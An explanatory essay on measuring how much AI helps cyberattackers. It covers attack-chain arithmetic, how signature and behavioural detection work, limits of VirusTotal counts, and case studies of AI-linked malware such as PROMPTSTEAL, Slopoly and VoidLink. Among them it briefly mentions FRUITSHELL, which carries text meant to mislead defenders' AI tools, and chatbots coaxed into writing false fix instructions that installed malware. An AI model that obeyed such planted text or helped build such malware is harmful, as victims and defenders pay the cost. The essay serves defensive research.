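# Measuring how much AI helps cyberattackers when the AI malware found so far is crude and easily detected

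## What uplift means and how malicious code is detected

In research on AI misuse, uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve with the other tools available. In a cyberattack, the attacker might be a teenager or an intelligence service, and AI might enable a break-in that would otherwise have failed, or just make it quicker. Developers and governments use estimates of uplift to decide how tightly to guard a model. An obvious source of evidence is the malware that security companies find and analyze.

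In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five malware families (groups of malicious programs that share code) that use AI. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) presented this as a sign that hackers were getting closer to using AI in earnest, while ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* and Assured Intelligence (2025) reported the view that some of the programs did not work, or that scanners caught them easily. Even if that view is right about every sample, the samples alone can't show how much AI helps attackers. The reason has to do with what malware is for and what it has to get past.

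### Malware and the attack chain

Malware is software that acts against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal passwords, copy documents to an attacker's server, or, in the case of ransomware, encrypt a disk so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The payload is the part of the malware that does the damage.

A payload is rarely enough to complete an attack. An attacker who wants a company's customer records first needs a foothold, perhaps through a phishing email, which tricks somebody into opening a file or typing in a password. Then the attacker has to run code there, gain wider permissions, move to other machines, find the records and get them out. These steps make up the attack chain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits nine kinds of attack into such steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue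 of attackers' tactics and techniques. The simulated corporate break-in in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a test of AI agents by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps.

Since every required step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the chance of success as

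$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that step *k* succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Long chains are unforgiving. With 32 steps at 95% each, the attacker gets through 19% of the time; at 99% each, 72%. Where the attacker has alternatives at a step, the arithmetic is kinder. If phishing works 30% of the time and an unpatched flaw gives entry 20% of the time, independently, at least one of them works with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

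So a bad payload can sink an attack, provided that the attack depends on it. But AI can also raise the chance of success at some other step and leave the payload as it was. Somebody who has a model write a convincing email, and then attaches an old payload bought from another criminal, leaves no AI-written malware for anyone to find. In the models of Murray and colleagues the largest gain from the AI of 2025 came in amateur phishing, a scenario that contains no step for evading defences at all. (Most of their figures come from language models standing in for human experts, and they call the results illustrative, so the size of that gain shouldn't carry much weight.)

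### How security software catches malicious code

Signature detection recognises a malicious file by matching it to known files or code patterns. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file changes its hash. Looser signatures match a characteristic stretch of code or text, so they can still work after small edits. The check takes little computing power and happens before the file runs, but it only works if somebody has already seen the malware or something close to it.

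Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does when it runs. A program that opens thousands of documents in a minute and overwrites each with scrambled data is probably ransomware, no matter who wrote it or how new the code is. This makes behavioural detection especially useful against AI-written malware. A model can produce a new version of a program on request, which makes signatures less effective, but the new version still has to do things that behavioural detection can spot, such as stealing passwords or encrypting the disk.

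Heuristics, which fall between the two, are rules of thumb that score a file for suspicious features without needing an exact match. They catch more unknown malware but also raise more false alarms.

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a simulated one, on which analysts run a suspicious file and watch what it does. VirusTotal's *In-house Sandboxes* lists what sandboxes record, such as the files the program writes, the settings it changes and the internet domains it contacts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does a similar job on the computers people work at. It records activity, alerts on or blocks suspicious behaviour, and sends activity records, called telemetry, to the vendor.

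An alert reports malware but does not block it. If EDR software raises an alert at 3 a.m. and the security team reads it at nine, the malware has been detected, but the customer records may already be gone. A sandbox verdict is even weaker evidence that a victim was protected, since it describes what happened on an analyst's machine. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, therefore counted sandbox verdicts, presence on customers' machines and alerts on those machines separately when it searched for AI-related malware.

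The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that a stated product flags under stated conditions. The pass rate is the share that run on the target without being stopped. The two rates add up to 100% only if the product stops everything it flags and everything it misses runs. An unflagged payload that crashes on launch, for example, counts toward neither rate.

Press accounts often rely on a third number, the count of scanners on VirusTotal that flag a file. VirusTotal is a free service to which anyone can upload a file. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect uploads, and the results go both to the person who sent the file and to the companies behind the scanners, which use them to improve their products. A detection rate is the share of many malicious samples that one product catches, so a count of 26 scanners out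 of 70 for a single file is not a detection rate of 37%. A victim typically has only one or two of those products, so the count matters less than whether those products caught the file.

The count is also wrong in other ways, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* warns that the service runs command-line versions of the scanners. The desktop versions may add behavioural analysis, so they might still catch a file that the scanner on VirusTotal misses. VirusTotal also notes that companies often tune their engines specially for the service, with stronger heuristics and unfinished signatures, so the scanner there can flag a file that the commercial product misses. The count for a given file also tends to climb after the first upload, because vendors receive the samples that they failed to detect. A count from November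 may therefore be a poor guide to how many scanners would have detected the file when the attacker used it in June.

An expert quoted by Assured Intelligence called a sample easily detected because more than a third of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it. For the reasons above, that detection rate is consistent with most potential victims being safe, but also with most being exposed.

### Uplift as a comparison

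Uplift is a change in what a person achieves, which even good detection results don't measure because they describe malware. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they define a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to a language model changes human performance on a task, compared with what would have happened without that access. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

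Write $Y_{\text{AI}}$ for what the attacker achieves with AI and $Y_0$ for the baseline, what the same attacker achieves without it. Uplift can then take two forms:

$$\text{difference} = Y_{\text{AI}} - Y_0 \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{Y_{\text{AI}}}{Y_0}$$

The difference in success rates and the ratio between them can rank cases in opposite orders. An attacker who goes from 1 success in 100 attempts to 3 gains two percentage points and a factor of three. Another who goes from 50 to 60 gains ten points and a factor of 1.2. The first got more help by the ratio, and the second by the difference. The ratio also can't be computed when the baseline is zero, which is a problem because many people worry most about the novice who could do nothing before.

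Both forms of uplift appear in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. On the easiest of its three attack chains, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The speed gains were not statistically significant, and the gains in completing whole chains generally weren't either, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the two forms than as an estimate of the size of the effect.

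Companies' safety policies don't all make the comparison. Anterola and colleagues compare the large developers' cyber thresholds, using policy versions from 2025 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the harm added relative to a world without generative AI. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack from end to end, and specify no baseline. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a third wording, "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. This wording uses the right baseline but doesn't define how much uplift counts as material.

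Measuring uplift requires specifying the attacker, the task, the baseline, the outcome, the date and the model.

The attacker comes first because the same tool helps some people more than others. Crude AI-written code is useless to a team with its own malware developers, but it might give someone else their first working tool. Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. In their models, AI doesn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse.

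The task used to measure uplift can be a single step or a whole operation. In the RAND trial, uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each chain, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. A study that tested only those first questions would have found more uplift.

Choosing the baseline is the main difficulty in measuring uplift, because an attacker without AI can still use a search engine, copy published code, or rent a ready-made kit. Suppose that someone manages five successful attacks a month with AI. If the same person would have managed none alone, two with a search engine and five with a rented kit, then the uplift is five, three or zero, depending on the baseline. Zero is plausible, since Google Threat Intelligence Group found that many AI tools on underground forums advertised similar technical capabilities to conventional ones. Some of the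 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed limit the comparison group to basic internet search, while others allow human experts or other software, so it is risky to compare uplift across studies.

AI may help an attacker succeed more often, work faster, spend less or make more attempts, and it can improve one of these while worsening another. A study that measures only success on a fixed set of tasks can't show whether AI lets attackers make more attempts.

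Uplift results should be reported with both the date and the model tested. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that AI available in April 2026 spreads offensive capability much more widely than the language models of 2025 did. Some of the same researchers had found little uplift in their trial with the older models. Even a model's name may not identify exactly what was tested. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues saw a model refuse more requests after an update and could not return to the earlier version.

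### Quality, success and harm

Concluding that AI doesn't help attackers because the samples are bad treats three different quantities as one.

Quality per output refers to whether a single piece of code runs, does what its author wanted, and evades security software. Laboratory tests and VirusTotal counts provide evidence only about this quality.

Success per attacker is the number of attacks one attacker successfully carries out in a given period. It depends on quality, the number of attempts, and how well the other steps of the attack chain go.

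Total harm adds up the damage over all attackers. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

with $N$ the number of attempts a year, $P_{\text{success}}$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm per success. The contribution of AI is this product with AI minus the same product at baseline, summed over the types of attack. Murray and colleagues use nearly the same scheme but split $N$ into the number of attackers and the number of attempts that each one makes. The split is worth keeping, because AI could act on either.

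When newcomers join, total successes can rise while the average per attacker falls. Suppose 100 attackers each have two successes a month, and AI then tempts 400 beginners to try, each of whom succeeds once every four months. The beginners add 100 successes a month, which raises the total from 200 to 300, but the average per attacker drops from 2 to 0.6. Most of the malware in circulation might now come from beginners, and anyone who samples it will correctly find that the typical attacker has become less competent. How much total harm has risen also depends on $h$. If the beginners can only hit home computers while the experienced attackers hit hospitals, the extra 100 successes may add little harm.

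### When worse code brings more successes

A single attacker can produce the same effect without any newcomers. In a hypothetical example, an attacker without AI makes 10 payloads a month and sends each to a different target. With AI, the same attacker makes 100 a month, of lower quality.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads a month | 10 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| Pass rate | 20% | 5% |
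| Payloads stopped | 8 | 95 |
| Successes | 2 | 5 |

The AI-written payloads are worse by every measure of quality. A researcher who collected them would correctly report that security software caught 95 in 100, up from 80. But the attacker succeeds 2.5 times as often, which amounts to three more successes a month.

Murray and colleagues separate the two effects. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, here 5% divided by 20%, or 0.25. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, here 10. Their product is 2.5, so the expected number of successful attacks is 2.5 times as high with AI. Examining only malware samples measures just the efficacy uplift.

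By the same arithmetic, worse code gets more payloads past detection if output grows by a larger factor than the pass rate shrinks. At a detection rate of 95%, the attacker needs more than 40 payloads a month to beat the old two successes. At 98% the figure is 100, and at 99% it is 200. Better detection therefore hurts this attacker, and a rate close enough to 100% would defeat any output a person could plausibly manage, but 95% is further from that rate than it sounds.

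The example assumes that every payload that gets past the security software works, every flagged one is stopped, and all successes are equally valuable. It also assumes that each target receives only one payload, because the calculation is different for repeated attempts against the same target. A more doubtful assumption is that the pass rate stays at 5% however many payloads are sent. If the hundred payloads resemble one another, a signature written for the first few may catch the rest, and vendors speed this up by sharing samples.

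The tenfold increase in output deserves the most suspicion because the whole result depends on it. Besides code, an attacker needs targets, a way to deliver the payload, servers to control it and time to exploit whatever gets through. In the risk models of Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest driver of change, and the simulated experts gave reasons such as a lack of infrastructure and the greater risk of attracting the police. Simulated experts are weak evidence, but the objection is sensible, and a claim that AI multiplies attempts needs separate support from counts of real attacks.

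### When AI lowers success

AI can also leave an attacker worse off. Suppose an attacker has 40 hours a month and spends four on each handmade payload, which gives ten payloads and two successes, as before. The attacker then starts using a model whose code looks finished but crashes. Sorting and repairing that code takes 24 hours and yields six payloads with a 5% pass rate, or 0.3 successes on average. The remaining 16 hours yield four handmade payloads, which add 0.8 successes at the original 20% rate. The monthly total falls from 2 successes to 1.1.

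In this case and the previous one, security software catches exactly 95% of the AI-written payloads. But AI multiplied the attacker's successes by 2.5 in one case and cut them by nearly half in the other. Because the detection rate is the same in both, we need the hours and the output to tell them apart.

There is some evidence that AI can hinder the people who use it. In the RAND trial, the models refused requests from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times, which Aguirre and colleagues say made them less efficient. Murray and colleagues estimated that expected harm was lower with the AI of 2025 than without any AI in two of their nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. Their simulated experts reasoned that the tools would cause "operational friction" and might mislead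 their users. Part of the drop in expected harm may be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowers the average when the baseline is skewed.

Using AI can expose attackers in ways that a scan of their finished malware would not show. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Gemini, Google's own model, for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. The request gave both to Google, which used them to disrupt the wider campaign.

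## Reading reports on samples of AI malware

Most public evidence about AI malware comes from security companies' reports on programs they have found. Google's report of November 2025 divided the press. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) was among the dismissive reactions, and its full headline adds that the families "are easily detected".

### Google's five families

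Google Threat Intelligence Group lists five malware families with what it calls novel AI capabilities.

| Family | Function | Role of AI | Status, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program | Asks Gemini to rewrite its source code | Experimental |
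| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | Has a model write scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Has a model write the commands that do the collecting | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services for software developers | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

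Ars Technica claims in its headline that AI developed these families, that they don't work, and that security software detects them easily.

Google doesn't say a model wrote the code of any of the five. Its table covers what AI does while the malware runs or, for FRUITSHELL, what the malware tries to do to the defenders' AI. CivAI's *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware* also interprets the report as being about malware that uses AI as it runs, which it treats as a step beyond having AI write the code. This matters for measuring uplift because, if a person wrote PROMPTFLUX by hand, its bugs aren't evidence of how well models write malware.

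Google found that PROMPTFLUX had unfinished features, with the self-rewriting function switched off, and judged that it could not compromise a victim's network or device. Google made that judgement only about PROMPTFLUX. It reported that APT28, a Russian state-backed group, had used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had identified the same program in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG, and it reached victims through emails disguised as official documents. Google also saw newer samples with changes to the code, so someone apparently thought the program was worth developing further. However, "observed in operations" doesn't mean "successful", and Google doesn't say how many victims any of the three programs had or how much they stole.

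Google gives no detection figures for any of the five families. The scanner counts for PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT in Assured Intelligence came from an outside commentator. Google's text therefore supports the headline's "fail to work" claim for only one of the five families, and it doesn't support the other two claims for any of them.

### Questions to ask of a report

Reports of AI malware cover three kinds of sample, and a reader needs to know which kind a sample is before judging its quality. AI-written malware is malicious code that a language model produced, wholly or partly, before the attack. It can show whether models save malware developers time or let beginners work without a developer. Malware that queries a model calls one while it runs, whether a person or a model wrote the code. This helps attackers in a different way, but the malware depends on a service that the provider can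 withdraw. Google, for example, disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX. AI-branded malware is ordinary malware that poses as an AI product to attract victims, and it provides no evidence about uplift. The 405 samples in Unit 42's search included cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the filename.

A program can belong to more than one of these categories, since a model may have written malware that also queries a model. FRUITSHELL doesn't belong to any of them, based on the evidence Google gives. It tries to fool the defenders' AI, so it isn't relevant to how much AI helps attackers.

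Even when malware queries a model, the query may add little. PROMPTSTEAL uses fixed prompts to get ordinary commands for listing system information and copying documents, which a programmer could have written directly into the malware. APT28 may have had a reason to prefer the model, but using one doesn't mean the group achieved more.

Reports on AI malware sometimes describe research prototypes, which need to be distinguished from attacks. PROMPTLOCK looks like criminal ransomware, but according to *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, from New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, researchers at the school developed it as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. A prototype can show that a method is feasible, but its flaws aren't evidence that criminals are failing, because criminals didn't build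 it. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* likewise describes many announcements of "first-ever AI malware" as narrow research demonstrations with unclear real-world impact.

The right standard of quality depends on what the attacker needed the code to do. Malware sent by email fails if the security software on the recipient's computer stops it. A script that an intruder runs by hand on a machine they already control may only have to finish once, so it can be ugly, repetitive and full of unused functions and still do what the attacker needs.

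How the company got the sample also matters. A sample recovered from a victim's server reached at least one target, but if it turned up on VirusTotal, the developer may have uploaded it as a test, and there may be no victim. Malware that nobody has noticed doesn't appear in any report, so it is partly circular to conclude from published samples that AI malware is easy to detect.

### How analysts recognise AI-written code

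Attackers rarely say that they used AI, so analysts usually infer it from habits of language models, such as a comment on every step, wordy log messages, variable names that describe exactly what the variable holds, and placeholder names that were never replaced. This works best on scripts, because they are text files that the computer reads directly and they still contain everything the model wrote. Most larger programs are compiled into machine instructions, which discards the comments and usually most of the names. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* warns that AI authorship is much harder to spot in compiled malware.

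Some signs of AI use remain after compilation, because a compiler keeps the messages that a program prints or logs. Elastic found numbered steps in the debug messages of PHANTOMPULSE, a compiled remote-access program, and took them as a strong indication of AI coding assistance. A developer who removes such signs before release leaves analysts much less evidence.

Careless work is therefore over-represented among the samples that analysts call AI-written. Suppose that models write 100 malicious programs, of which 60 are crude and 40 are good. Analysts recognise the model's hand in half of the crude ones but in only one in 20 of the good ones. They will label 30 crude programs and 2 good ones as AI-written:

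$$\text{crude share of labelled samples} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05} \approx 94\%$$

The true share is 60%. Analysts mistake the other 68 programs, more than half of them good, for human work. Anyone who compares the programs labeled as AI-written with those labeled as human-written will conclude that models write worse malware than they do. I invented the recognition rates here, and I know of no good measurement of the real ones.

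Analysts can also mistake human-written malware for AI-written malware, because people write tidy comments too and a forgotten placeholder may come from a tutorial. None of the companies whose cases follow gives an error rate for its attributions.

### Slopoly, a mediocre backdoor that worked

In early 2026 IBM X-Force, IBM's threat research team, investigated a ransomware attack by Hive0163, a criminal group behind several major attacks with Interlock ransomware. The team found a script on an infected server and named it Slopoly. The script is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker keep coming back to a computer.

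IBM X-Force thinks a language model probably wrote the script. The code has extensive comments, thorough logging and error handling, and an unused function. One comment describes the script as polymorphic, meaning it can change its own code, but it can't. X-Force called the script "mediocre at best", and IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) emphasizes the script's poor quality in its headline.

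But Hive0163 needed a backdoor, and Slopoly is a fully functional one. It reports to the attackers' server, waits for commands and runs them. The group used it to keep access to the infected server for more than a week.

AI may have added almost nothing to this attack. Hive0163 got in by tricking somebody into running a malicious command, then installed two backdoors from its existing toolkit. It used Slopoly only late in the attack. X-Force couldn't recover any of the commands the group sent through Slopoly, and suspects the group was testing it on a live target.

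X-Force stresses development time, believing that AI lets attackers build such tools in a fraction of the time they used to need. This is plausible, but X-Force doesn't say how long Slopoly or a comparable handmade backdoor took to build. It also expects a benefit that ratings of code quality would not capture. If attackers can make a new backdoor for every job and throw it away afterwards, investigators will find it harder to link one attack to another.

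### The reconnaissance script of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 an intruder logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script to map Active Directory, which keeps track of a Windows network's users, computers and groups. Windows had logged the script's text, so the security company Huntress could rebuild the script from telemetry, as it explains in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates the Huntress report to 8 July.

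The signs that AI wrote this script are unusually good. Its title ends in "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code ran. It tries five ways of finding the network's main server, where a human programmer would probably have chosen one or two. It also produces a formatted report of the stolen information, which a thief has little use for. The attacker never replaced an example server name in the code. Any one of these signs might have another explanation, but together they're persuasive.

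They are also signs of carelessness, and Huntress describes the script as noisy. But the most embarrassing flaw, the placeholder, is in the last of the five methods, so it would only have mattered if the other four had failed. The intruder needed a list of what was on the network, which doesn't require elegant code. About half an hour later, the intruder brought in a legitimate tool for copying data to cloud storage.

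The baseline is high in this case, because ready-made tools already map Active Directory. Huntress points out that security software recognises the best known of them immediately, whereas nobody had seen this script before. So AI may have helped the intruder evade signature detection, though not behavioural detection. But the intruder went on to use a well-known tool to search for shared folders, and so doesn't seem to have worried much about signatures. Huntress says that AI wasn't "changing the game" in this incident.

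### HONESTCUE and the dull uses of AI

The most novel sample in Google Threat Intelligence Group's update of 12 February 2026 is HONESTCUE. It sends Gemini a fixed request for source code and runs the code it gets back, which downloads and starts another piece of malware.

Google first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025 and collected many slightly different samples. A single submitter appears to have uploaded all of them to VirusTotal, and may have been testing the malware against antivirus software. Google suspects that the developer is one person or a small group with limited technical sophistication, and that the malware is at the proof-of-concept stage. It hasn't linked the malware to any known group and reports no victims. The number of samples therefore mostly reflects how often somebody revised one project, and counting samples would miss an attacker who never uploads anything.

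The same update describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit (a ready-made fake website for stealing passwords) that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange. COINBAIT is less novel, but a fake login page doesn't have to be original to work. It also has a closer connection to crime, because Google links part of its use to a financially motivated group. Google infers from wordy log messages and from links to Lovable, an AI website builder, that the developer used AI to build the kit.

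In another campaign, attackers got chatbots to write false instructions for fixing common computer problems, then led victims to the shared conversations. People who followed the instructions installed ATOMIC, an established program for stealing information from Macs. An analyst with only a copy of ATOMIC could not tell that AI had helped to deliver it.

Google concluded that it had not yet seen government-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities from AI, but it reports that attackers became more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Doing familiar tasks faster is also uplift, though Google doesn't quantify it.

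### VoidLink and the exposed server

The strongest evidence of AI authorship in any of these cases comes from VoidLink, a malware framework for long-term access to Linux servers. Check Point, a security company, found samples of it in December 2025. Its initial report, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, describes 37 plug-in modules and credits the developers with a high level of technical expertise across several programming languages, but doesn't mention AI authorship.

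A week later Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the framework, probably under the direction of one person. The developer had left a server directory open to the public. It held source code, planning documents and helper files from TRAE, an AI programming environment, which had automatically saved parts of the developer's instructions to the model.

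The plans described three teams working for months, but Check Point had watched the malware grow far faster. The source code also followed the plans' coding rules very closely. When the researchers gave the documents to a model in TRAE, it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* calls this evidence compelling, and it is much stronger than inferring AI use from tidy comments.

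The earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025. By 4 December, according to a test report, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) compares that week with the 30 weeks in the plans and presents the 30 weeks as the normal time for such a project. This would be a thirtyfold speed-up, but the 30 weeks come from planning documents that a model wrote for teams that didn't exist, so they are not a baseline. Nobody measured how long this developer, or anyone else, would have needed without AI.

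The week itself is also doubtful as a measure of the whole project. The developer seems to have given the model a small existing codebase to start from. On 10 February Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported on attackers who were using VoidLink. Cisco Talos knew of victims going back to September, before the earliest plan, and reconciles the dates by supposing that those attacks used version 1.0 and that the documents describe version 2.0. It refers to a development time of around two months, which it thinks a small team would have struggled to match without AI. So AI probably did save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much. (Nor do 88,000 lines guarantee quality. Check Point's own list of modules includes one that wouldn't work.)

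The victims that Cisco Talos reported also change how we should classify VoidLink. Check Point had seen no infections when it published its first report, so the framework could have been taken for an unused prototype. Its status still isn't settled, because Cisco Talos can't rule out that the activity was a red-team exercise, an attack that an organisation commissions to test its own defences.

VoidLink is a test of how well analysts recognise AI-written code. Check Point's researchers had noticed leftover development material in many of the samples and still attributed the malware to a skilled team. But Sysdig, another security company, reported boilerplate typical of language models in mid-January, a few days before Check Point disclosed the AI authorship, so at least one team could see signs of AI without hindsight. Downing, in *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue,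 points to numbered phase labels and verbose debug messages in the compiled program as signs of AI. This is weaker evidence that analysts can recognise AI-written code, because Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates the analysis to 9 February, when anyone following the story already knew what to look for.

Check Point Research now advises analysts to assume AI involvement by default, even without visible signs. That's reasonable for a defender who doesn't want to underestimate an opponent, but it doesn't help measure uplift, because if every sample counts as AI-assisted, there are no unassisted samples to compare with.

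Scholes (2026) argues in *AI malware*, an article for the security company Expel, that effective malware still takes expertise and that low-skill attackers get low-quality results from AI. Check Point says VoidLink's developer has deep security knowledge, which fits this view. But this view also implies that beginners' bad code is a poor guide to what AI does for experts, who leave far fewer traces on criminal forums, according to Check Point.

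### What a set of samples can show

One sample is enough to prove that a kind of malware exists. If X-Force is right that AI wrote Slopoly, then AI-written malware has worked in at least one real attack. PROMPTSTEAL proves that a state-backed group has used malware that queries an AI model. Samples also show which methods attackers are trying, so defenders can prepare before those methods work well. But even a large number of broken samples can't rule out working ones that nobody has found.

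Rates can't be calculated from samples alone, because a rate needs a denominator. Google observed three of its five malware families in operations, but it chose the five for their novel use of AI, so this doesn't mean attackers have deployed 60% of AI malware. A rise in reports might not mean a rise in attacks either, since companies may be looking harder.

Samples also can't show uplift. For Slopoly, an analyst would need to know how Hive0163 would have kept its access to the server without AI. The group already had two other backdoors in the network, so it would probably have kept that access anyway.

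## Testing how often security software detects AI-written malware

Measuring a detection rate requires collecting a set of malicious programs, testing them against named products and counting how many each product catches. Antivirus testers do this regularly with ordinary malware. The two academic studies described below did something similar with code from language models, but both left out steps that could change their results a lot.

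### Choosing the samples

A broken program that a scanner misses can look like one that evades detection. Suppose a model writes 100 programs intended as malware, of which 60 work and 40 crash or do nothing harmful. If a scanner flags 90% of the working programs and 30% of the rest, it flags 54 + 12 = 66 programs. Its detection rate appears to be 66%, even though it catches 90% of the working malware, because 28 of the 34 programs it misses don't work.

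The tester should therefore run every sample on an isolated machine without security software and check that it works. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, did this by hand for 120 new ransomware samples they had made by disguising four known programs. They chose ransomware partly because it is easy to see when it has scrambled the files and displayed a ransom note. Spyware is harder to check because it needs data to steal and a server to send the data to, so the test setup has to include both.

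The test also needs a comparison set of human-written malware, matched as closely as possible for function, programming language, packaging and age. Without it, a low detection rate might have nothing to do with AI. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) looked up VirusTotal results for 635,000 samples from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. On average, 33% of scanners flagged a sample from one malware family, and 77% flagged a sample from another. A careless choice of families could easily produce a gap that size between the AI and human sets. Ideally, the tester would give the same specifications to a model and to human programmers, and test both sets of programs before anyone else had seen them.

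Testing only a few samples also leaves the detection rate uncertain. If a product catches 19 of 20, the measured rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Adding near-copies of the same program does little to reduce this uncertainty, since a product that detects one will often detect the others.

### Scanning files and running them

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, has a good procedure for the next steps. For its *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), the testers took 10,000 recent, common samples and grouped variants so that no one malware program would dominate. They installed 20 named consumer products on up-to-date Windows 11 machines with default settings. Each product scanned the files without an internet connection and then with one. The testers then ran every sample the product had missed, to give behavioural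 detection a chance. A product failed on a sample if it didn't prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time.

| Stage | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by scanning offline | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Detected by scanning online | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Stopped before, during or after running | 99.09% | 99.98% |

These figures are a baseline for ordinary malware, and they show how much the results depend on whether testers only scan the samples or also run them. Panda, which had the lowest detection rates in scans, missed 11.8% of the samples when it scanned them online. Once the testers ran the samples, only 0.83% got through. A test that ended with the scan would have overestimated the pass rate by a factor of 14.

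Detection rates also depend on whether the software is connected to the internet. McAfee's product detected 86.1% of the files offline and 99.2% online, so a result for "McAfee" means little without the settings. Testing 20 products also doesn't give 20 independent results, because eight of them use a scanning engine from another company.

Company networks usually run different products, so they need their own tests. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026) covers 16 business products. To certify a business product in July 2026, AV-Comparatives (2026) required a score of at least 90% in its malware test and no false alarms on common business software. A certified product could still let through one malware sample in ten.

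If an EDR product blocks the first step of an attack, the tester can't learn whether it would have detected the later ones. For its *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives ran a 14-step attack with the products in detection-only mode, so that the attack could continue. The test measures how much of the attack a security team could see, but it can't give a pass rate because the products weren't allowed to stop anything.

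AV-Comparatives doesn't report separately on AI-written samples, so its baseline has no AI counterpart yet.

### Retesting and false alarms

Detection rates change over time, so a measured rate applies only to the date of the scan. Haq and colleagues scanned 1,500 recent samples on VirusTotal every day for 90 days. At the start, an average of about 64% of scanners flagged each sample. The figure rose to almost 69% within 30 days and then stayed flat. The samples had reached MalwareBazaar between four and eleven days before the first scan, so the study did not measure detection in the first few days, when an attacker would most likely be using a new file.

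The same problem affects the figures above 99% in the table. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about four weeks to study even the newest samples. A payload created on the day of the test would be harder to detect, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Repeat scans also guard against noise. Zhu and colleagues had 65 scanners check 14,423 files daily for over a year, and more than half of the changes in verdict were soon reversed, usually by the next day. Scanners sometimes changed a verdict even though their version had not changed. Yet 104 of the 115 academic papers the researchers reviewed relied on a single snapshot of VirusTotal's results.

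Testing a sample can spoil later tests of it, because security products may send new files to their vendors. Zhu and colleagues disconnected their machines from the internet when they tested desktop products, which prevents such uploads but also disables the cloud checks that some products depend on. A reasonable compromise is to scan the samples offline first, then scan them online, then run them, and upload them to VirusTotal last.

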